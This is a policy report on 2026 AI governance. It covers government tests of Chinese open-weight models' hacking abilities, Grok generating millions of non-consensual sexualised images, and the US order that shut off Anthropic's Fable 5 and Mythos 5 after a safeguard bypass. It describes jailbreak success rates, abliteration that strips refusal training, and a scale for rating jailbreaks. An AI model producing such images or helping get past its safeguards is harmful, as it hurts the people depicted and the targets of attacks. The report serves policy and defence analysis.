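| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
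|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning known software flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

GLM-5.2 was level with the American models on science and mathematics, but every model scored close to full marks, so the tests barely separated them. It was well behind on hacking and software. CAISI estimated that its hacking skills matched those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The AI Security Institute in Britain, an American ally, ran its own tests. It also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but was closer to the older Opus 4.5 on longer attacks.

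GLM-5.2 had better safeguards than earlier Chinese models. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded, and the model refused most openly malicious requests. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step, with no malicious purpose stated. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, without any extra filters that Z.ai's service might apply, while the American models had their filters on during the safeguard tests. The comparison may therefore be unfair to Z.ai's service, but it accurately reflects what a person gets by downloading the weights.

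Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American institutes, which had no power to delay the release of the weights, published a joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested the model in a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack. The network had no active defenders, so the results show a danger mainly to small, weakly protected organisations.

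In its latest assessment, published on 17 September 2026, CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and about four months behind leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Z.ai had warned of the model's hacking capabilities and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

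Two weeks do not seem to have been enough. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing models, but others report similar results. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the firm's offensive tasks and completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. Japan's AI safety institute also tested the model and rated its ability to write attack code at more than twice that of its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). An advantage of open weights is that any receiving state with the staff and chips can test the model without asking the developer.

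### American companies and Chinese weights

American companies were adopting competing Chinese models while American agencies were removing DeepSeek. On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the investigation focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, which used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Companies told the committees that the models were cheap, easy to adapt and good enough.

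Nobody knows how common this is. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In August 2026, 60% of its American traffic went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warn that this could greatly understate the total, because OpenRouter's data does not include companies that run models on their own machines. The figure could also be too high, because OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around between models and its data omits large firms that buy directly from OpenAI. Airbnb, for one, said that it ran overwhelmingly on American models and used a few Chinese ones through American hosts.

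The price advantage is also less clear than per-token prices suggest. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, the fragment of text by which providers charge. But in CAISI's 2025 tests, one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best to reach a similar level of performance. This can happen when the model with the lower price uses more tokens. For example, a model priced at a tenth as much per token costs 50% more per job if it needs 15 times as many tokens. The 2026 models may well be better value than DeepSeek's were, but a company has to compare the cost of finished work to know.

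The chairs compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. They recommend an American open-weight initiative, bills of materials, regular testing of Chinese models, and a bar on using them in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Uren likes the idea of an American initiative but finds the account of the risks vague, since any AI system may contain flaws that tests miss, wherever it was made. The investigation may already have had some effect. Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX, which has owned Cursor since August, also has a commercial reason to replace Kimi, because it develops the Grok models.

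### The arguments over publishing weights

Low cost is only part of the appeal of open models. OCBC, a large bank in Singapore, has built about 30 internal tools on open models from Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley*. A bank using open models can keep its data in-house and switch when a better model appears.

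The case for independence became stronger after the American order of June 2026 shut off Anthropic's best models. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, goes further, arguing that security comes from broad access, not from technological barriers, according to the South African news site TechCentral. His argument has some merit because defenders can use the same skills to find and fix flaws, including defenders in countries that no American company has chosen as a partner.

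The case against releasing model weights is that developers cannot recall them and users can cheaply remove the safeguards. These safeguards are largely a trained tendency to refuse, which users can train away or suppress by editing the weights, a technique called abliteration. The House committee puts the cost of removing them at a few thousand dollars of computing. CAISI therefore treats its own jailbreak results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse an open model.

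Because Anthropic kept the weights of Mythos Preview, it could limit access in April 2026 to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3 arrived about five months later with similar skills. In Anthropic's tests, it produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. Restricting Mythos therefore gave defenders a head start of only a few months, but they would have had none if Anthropic had published the weights in April.

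The two sides disagree less about most releases than it seems. Publishing a model that is no more dangerous than those already available adds little risk and still brings the full benefits of lower cost, privacy and independence. The risk comes mainly from models with greater dangerous capabilities than any that people can already download, as GLM-5.3 had in hacking. Those models should be tested thoroughly before release, and only China's government has direct power to require this of Z.ai or DeepSeek.

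### What Chinese law requires

China reviews AI before domestic release under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. Any public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any general chatbot, must pass a security assessment, and the company must register its algorithm with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company tests the model on at least 1,000 questions from a prepared bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. The standard mostly covers political content, discrimination, commercial violations and personal rights, not whether a model can hack into computer systems.

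These rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt research and internal use, and they do not regulate the publication of weights for users abroad, so a Chinese company that only posted a model on a foreign platform would need no approval. DeepSeek and Z.ai also run chatbots in China, so versions of their models go through the domestic process, but the approval applies to the service, including its filters. A foreign user who downloads the weights gets the effects of the training but not those filters. The rules are stricter about foreign AI services entering China, which the authorities can block if they break Chinese rules.

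Beijing has so far had reasons to allow the release of open weights. The House committee quotes a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". This may be changing, as some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Such a restriction would finally require a government decision before publication, though probably to protect China's lead rather than foreign banks. Users abroad would keep the copies they already have, but these would soon fall behind because new models appear every few months. Countries that chose Chinese weights to avoid depending on Washington would then find that they depend on Beijing for newer models.

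## Grok's sexualised images in January 2026 and the response of many regulators

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, an Elon Musk company now called SpaceXAI, and comes as part of Musk's social network, X. Unlike a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's R1, it stays under its developer's control. In January 2026 authorities in Asia, Europe and North America all wanted it to stop producing sexualised pictures of real people who had not consented.

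X users could already reply to someone's photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and the Grok account would publicly post the altered picture. Complaints about this go back to May 2025. Just before Christmas that year, X added an "edit image" button that worked on any picture on the platform, according to an AFP report in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. The Independent dates the feature to 29 December. Users then digitally undressed huge numbers of women and children, and some asked for sexual poses or for blood and bruises. Previously, people had mostly needed a specialised app to make such an image and a separate step to spread it, whereas one short request on X did both.

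### How many images Grok made

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok generated in the 11 days from 29 December. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaling up gives an estimate of about 3 million sexualised images, or 190 a minute, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, or about 23,000 when scaled up.

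The New York Times (2026) instead ran two AI models over 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One identified images containing women and the other classified whether they were sexual. Staff checked a selection by hand. The newspaper estimated a total of 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or 200,000 a day. CCDH's figure was 273,000 a day, but it also included images of men and children.

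Sampling error makes little difference to the figure of 3 million. It matters more for the images of children, because the sample contained only 101 of them. Even if every image in the sample was classified correctly, the true total could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. The larger uncertainty is over what the totals mean. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had agreed to the edits, so the 3 million includes some lawful pictures. However, both counts cover only images that Grok posted publicly, not those people made privately on Grok's own app and website.

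### What X had to assess before launch

Two laws required X to assess such risks in advance. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) adds that a platform must send the Commission a special risk report before deploying features that have a critical impact on those risks. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) explains that Britain's Online Safety Act requires an updated risk assessment before any significant change to a service.

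X had published three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), and none of them mentioned Grok. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) notes that one report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to cover Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. The annual reports do not show whether X sent a separate report about image editing, and the European Commission is investigating whether it did. But internal documents cited by Vergnolle put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025, which makes a thorough assessment seem unlikely.

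X would have carried out even a proper assessment itself. Neither law required it to wait for outside testing or a regulator's approval before releasing the feature. Yet such a test would have been among the easiest pre-deployment evaluations to run, since anyone with a consenting adult's photo could have found out in a minute whether Grok would undress the person in it.

The laws also applied more fully to the platform where people shared the images than to the model that made them. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom (2026), explained that the Online Safety Act does not generally apply to images from a chatbot that a person uses alone. Ofcom could therefore investigate X over a picture the Grok account posted there, but not xAI over an identical illegal picture made on Grok's own website.

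### Who acted, and how fast

The table counts days from 29 December, so each figure is slightly too low if the button appeared before Christmas.

| Authority | First formal step | Days | Law or stated ground | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok, 10 January | 12 | The minister cited human rights, dignity and citizens' security online | Access restored 1 February |
| Malaysia | Suspended Grok, 11 January | 13 | Order of the communications regulator | Access restored 23 January |
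| United Kingdom | Ofcom investigation of X, 12 January | 14 | Online Safety Act | Still open |
| California | Attorney general's investigation of xAI, 14 January | 16 | State law | X announced new limits the same day |
| Philippines | Blocked Grok, 16 January | 18 | Laws on child pornography and cybercrime | Access restored 21 January |
| European Commission | Investigation of X, 26 January | 28 | Digital Services Act | Still open |
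| Netherlands | Court injunction, 26 March | 87 | Civil summary proceedings | Daily penalties for any breach |

Some authorities had acted informally before these dates. Ofcom wrote to X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. The Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. In India, the member of parliament Priyanka Chaturvedi asked the IT ministry to review Grok's safety mechanisms. Liberal.gr's *Συνεχίζεται η «επίθεση» κατά του Grok στη Βρετανία* listed India among the countries with inquiries under way by 12 January. Japan's government gave X's local subsidiary a written inquiry on 9 January. X had not replied a week later, and Japan's AI law carries no penalties.

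Privacy regulators and prosecutors also opened cases. Britain's Information Commissioner is examining how xAI used personal data in developing and deploying Grok, and Ireland's data protection authority opened a similar case in February. French police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February, and Musk did not attend an April hearing in France. Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law.

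Ofcom's case shows why a full investigation takes so long. The regulator sent X legally binding demands for information, and in February and March its researchers tested X and Grok from their own accounts. Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists this testing as a "behavioural audit". If Ofcom believes X broke the law, it must issue a provisional decision and consider X's reply before making a final one. Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision by 14 October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had narrowed the case to illegal content after X fixed a separate fault in its age checks for pornography.

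### What changed, and in which countries

X made its first change on 9 January, the day Ofcom's deadline expired and the day before Indonesia's block. The Grok account stopped posting images for non-paying users worldwide, but the change did not restrict what the images could show. Anyone could still make images with the edit button or Grok's own app and website.

On 14 January X announced two more measures. One stopped the Grok account from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and the company said it applied to all users. The other was a geoblock, a restriction based on the user's location. Channels TV's *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) reports that it stopped people from creating images of anyone in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" where this is illegal. X's wording suggests that only the geoblock was limited to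 those places, but Cyber Daily's *X claims fix of Grok nudity generation* (2026) presents the whole announcement that way.

Both measures were incomplete. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted that the changes reportedly covered Grok's public posts but not the Grok assistant inside X, and that on the morning of 15 January people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate pictures of real people in swimwear. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), citing an investigation by Wired, reported that dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok's website in June.

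No single authority can be credited with the worldwide change. By the time X announced it, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, Ofcom had opened its case and California's attorney general had announced another. The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks cannot have caused the earlier change of 9 January. The Philippines blocked Grok after the worldwide change, and lifted the block only once xAI had promised to remove specific tools.

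Ofcom won some changes for Britain alone, including a few that it had no clear power to order. In October, it reported that SpaceXAI had stopped people with British internet addresses from viewing, making or sharing pornographic images on the standalone service, and had stopped its companion chatbots from holding sexually explicit conversations with British users. A company can make this sort of change cheaply, and the product stays the same for users elsewhere.

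Geoblocking makes sense for pornography, because the aim is to protect the viewer, who is in Britain. It works badly for undressing, because the person harmed may be in a different country from the person typing the request. A geoblock in Britain stops a man in Leeds from undressing a colleague in a photo, but a man in a country with no such law can still do it. Indonesia's block had the same weakness, since people abroad could still use Grok to alter pictures of Indonesians.

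The Dutch injunction protects people according to where they live. According to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Amsterdam court prohibited Grok from undressing residents of the Netherlands without their explicit permission. It also barred X from offering Grok's function while people could still use it to make illegal images. Offlimits (2026), the Dutch organisation that brought the case, argues that the order has worldwide effect because Grok does not check where the people in its pictures live. On that reading, xAI has to withdraw the function everywhere or find a way to identify residents of the Netherlands.

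Offlimits is a party to the case, and the ruling is preliminary. The penalty is also small, at €100,000 a day up to a maximum of €10 million, whereas SpaceX estimated its legal exposure over Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market filing. The court's approach fits the harm better than any of the national blocks, but a court in a country with harsh speech laws could use the same reasoning to remove lawful functions from users everywhere.

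### Blocking a service or waiting for an investigation

Officials in Washington said that blocking X in Britain would be censorship. Sarah Rogers of the US State Department compared the idea to a "Russia-style X ban", according to City AM's *Ofcom investigation launched into Grok AI deepfakes on X*. Musk accused the British government of seeking "any excuse for censorship". Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, replied that the issue was violence against women and girls, not free speech.

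The critics had a point about X, because blocking it to stop one function would also have cut off people in Britain who use it to follow the news and argue about politics. Ofcom says the law sets a high bar for blocking because of the effect on freedom of expression. Ofcom must ask a court, which can approve a block only if it is proportionate to preventing significant harm.

But the three governments that did block something blocked Grok and left X running, so their citizens could still read and post there. They lost access to one chatbot, for 5 days in the Philippines, 12 in Malaysia and 22 in Indonesia, and could use others in the meantime. This was much like the earlier blocks of DeepSeek's app. Some people could not use Grok for lawful work, which is a real harm, but a far smaller one than losing a social network.

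Slower measures also had a drawback, because Grok was producing about 2,100 sexualised images of children a day at CCDH's estimated rate. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Offlimits went to court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly. Its injunction came 71 days after X's own worldwide restriction. If X had changed nothing in January, the choice would have been between a blunt block within two weeks and waiting up to three months for a more precise order.

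A short block of Grok, with a stated condition for lifting it, therefore seems justified in the second week of January, when the company had done little more than restrict the feature to subscribers, but a block of X does not. Regulators lacked an emergency order against the editing function alone, which would have left the rest of X and Grok available. The Dutch court showed that a judge can issue such an order, but its order came only at the end of March.

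Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and the Commission up to 6%, but neither had fined X over Grok by December 2026. X and the shopping platform Temu were the only companies to have been fined under the DSA, according to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*. X's fine of €120 million, issued in December 2025 after a two-year investigation, was for older breaches that included misleading blue checkmarks. X is contesting it in court, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support the company, as Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. While the US federal government was defending X abroad, California was investigating its sister company, xAI.

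A fine imposed years later does not help people whose pictures are already circulating, but it could change what a company does before its next launch if managers expect it to exceed what they gain by skipping the risk assessment. The EU has meanwhile banned AI systems that make such images, effective 2 December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when the DSA already required X to assess the risk. The Commission has not yet decided whether X did so.

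## The June 2026 US order that shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide

In June 2026 the US government got Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of the most capable AI models, switched off worldwide in about a day. It could do this because their developer, Anthropic, is a US company, based in San Francisco. By comparison, X took more than two weeks to restrict Grok worldwide under pressure from regulators in several countries.

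The dispute began with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in early April 2026 but had decided not to sell to the public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so they could repair their own software before attackers had similar tools. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*.

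Washington had no formal say over who could join, but it tried to keep the group small. The White House objected to Anthropic's plan that spring to add about 70 organisations, citing security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The security concern had some basis. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that members of a private online forum got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the program.

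Anthropic still expanded the program on 2 June. After several weeks of work with partners and the US government, it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. The countries included India, Japan, Germany and Canada, according to Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026). Many of the organisations run power, water or health systems, or maintain software that others depend on. Anthropic estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

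### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on the same day. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models were "covered frontier models". A developer could then choose to give officials access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom officials would help select. An unsigned draft had set the period at 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

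All of this was voluntary, and the order specifies that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release. It also defines covered models only by their hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not be covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of further gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks.

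### From release to shutdown in four days

Anthropic released its next models on Tuesday 9 June, before the agencies' deadline of 1 August. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block anything that looks like dangerous hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, to leave a margin for error. A week earlier, it had written that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of this kind and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

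A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government had known Fable 5 was coming and had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). On Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, showed officials a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed some of the model's safeguards. At least five other companies called with concerns. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. Washington time, they gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, according to an Anthropic source, but it did not do so.

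At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule covered foreign nationals abroad, those in the US on temporary visas and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

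Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Users lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available. Some of the original Glasswing partners, including Cisco and the security firm Dragos, also kept access to Mythos Preview, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

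On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of trusted partners and for the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic. The group consisted of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

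### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The bureau can issue such a letter quickly because it does not need formal agreement from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review ordinary licence applications. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, confirmed to a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review (S&P Global, 2026).

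The letter relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other provision is a regulation meant to keep American goods and technology away from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knows of no earlier case in which Commerce used these provisions to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

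A foreigner who types a question into Fable 5 also probably does not receive an export. American law does treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But a user of Fable 5 sees only its answers, not its weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to call this a release of the technology. Commerce took a similar view of cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have it.

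Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay casts doubt on whether this is enough. Engineers can also work backward from a finished program to its source code, yet under the regulations, giving the finished program to a foreign national in the United States is not a deemed export.

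Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Two Republican and two Democratic members of the House had already written to Lutnick, asking what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities and what would get the order lifted (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Commerce withdrew the controls a week after the lawsuit but did not give up its claim to the power to impose them. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they skip the voluntary route.

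### How serious the bypass was

Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same flaws and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, attackers could still use other models to get the results Amazon got from Fable 5 after it was shut off.

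Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but independent experts who examined the matter mostly agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and saw Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day. More than 100 security specialists, led by the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, asked the government to lift the order. According to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, they described models of this class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they complained the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". The first point weakens the second, because defenders lose less if other models are nearly as good. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better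 at this work than any other model.

The government gave its reasons mostly through unnamed officials. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. An official said any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration, so the government could first make sure its own defences were ready. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said the government had evaluated the risks itself. When pressed on this, he pointed to CAISI. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the shutdown and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

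A British test supported the US government's case better than Amazon's report did. The UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 that worked in single exchanges within hours, and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic disclosed this in its technical documentation for the model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking tasks. Both accounts can be true if the British jailbreak worked on a narrower set of requests.

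Even a narrow bypass is a reason to examine the safeguards closely, because only they keep the public from using the abilities Anthropic had restricted to Glasswing. But the order is harder to justify by a narrow bypass. If officials thought the safeguards were unreliable in general, blocking one technique should not have satisfied them. Yet when the controls ended, the only safeguard change Anthropic described was a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report.

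### What Anthropic agreed to

The new classifier, which Anthropic trained while working closely with the government, blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When it does, the user gets a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8 instead.

When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give designated officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release. It also promised to notify them of serious jailbreaks, share its threat reports before publishing them, provide staff and computing power for government testing, and help develop a voluntary standard for the whole industry. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which Bove suggests gave it an extra reason to settle, since investors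 would worry about a business whose main product the government could switch off.

Most of this resembles what Executive Order 14409 had made voluntary. One person familiar with the episode told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime", and OpenAI's next release supports that description. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*. OpenAI had shown officials the model's capabilities and told them which customers would take part. It called the limited release a short-term step and expected wider availability within weeks. No law required OpenAI to do any of this, but the shutdown of Fable 5 two weeks earlier gave it good reason to take the request seriously.

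### A scale for judging jailbreaks

Anthropic and Washington had argued about the severity of a jailbreak without any agreed way to measure it. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It has four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack the same technique unlocks.
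- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort someone needs to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily other people can obtain the technique.

In this invented example, a researcher gets a model to write working attacks on one brand of hospital scheduling software. Weaker models can find the software's flaws but cannot exploit them. The technique needs a specialist and about 40 attempts, and the researcher tells only the developer. A month later, someone posts a simplified version online that works on the first attempt. The scores below, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), are also invented.

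| Criterion | When reported | After the post |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 4 |
| Breadth | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 1 | 5 |
| Discoverability | 1 | 5 |
| Average | 1.75 | 3.75 |

At first, the developer could reasonably spend a few days on a careful fix and warn the software's maker. After the post, it should block such requests within hours, even if that also blocks some legitimate work. The jailbreak becomes urgent even though the model has not changed, so a developer that scores it only once would miss the increase in urgency.

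A plain average can mislead, though. A famous jailbreak might work on the first try for many kinds of hacking task but produce only what people can already get from free tools. It would score 1 for capability gain and 5 on the other three measures, for an average of 4, higher than the hospital attack ever reaches. A low capability gain should therefore limit the overall rating, however high the other scores are. Anthropic did not explain in its June outline how to combine the four scores.

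By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score very low on capability gain. CNAS proposes a rival scale that includes depth, which is whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a conversation or an agent's long task. The British jailbreak would rate higher on depth than one that works for only a single answer.

Who scores a jailbreak matters as much as the criteria, since a developer has a reason to rate jailbreaks of its own product as minor, and a competitor may have a reason to rate them as serious. CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models. The industry has since proposed a standards body that would test frontier models. Anthropic's own tests suggest that trying Amazon's technique on a few other models before sending the letter could have settled much of the argument.

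### Customers and governments abroad

The shutdown interrupted work at many companies, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the security and technology industries. Customers could not always fix the problem by choosing another model from a menu. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to search for internal tools and agents that called the models automatically, including any software set to adopt the newest version.

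The damage was probably limited because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and Opus 4.8 could do much of the same work. A similar order against a model that hospitals had used for a year would do far more harm, particularly if it also covered older models.

The order complicated talks on giving the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos. Anthropic had offered access in late May, and the two sides were still negotiating secure arrangements in early June, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. ENISA got Mythos 5 only in September, as Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports. The American organisations that Lutnick approved had waited two weeks. Neither ENISA nor Britain's AI Security Institute got the newer Mythos 5.1.

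The Canadian government had gained access to Mythos earlier in June. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call". Cohere would benefit if customers left American suppliers. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (Rieger, 2026) reports that others wanted countries like Canada to secure guaranteed access to foreign models. In a July action plan, the European Commission acknowledged that most frontier abilities come from outside the EU and that their availability often depends on opaque decisions. Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, doubt that Europe can build its own frontier models fast enough. IAPP, in *The Anthropic episode*, objects to calling the order a "kill switch" for Europe because Europe's dependence, though real, extends well beyond this order.

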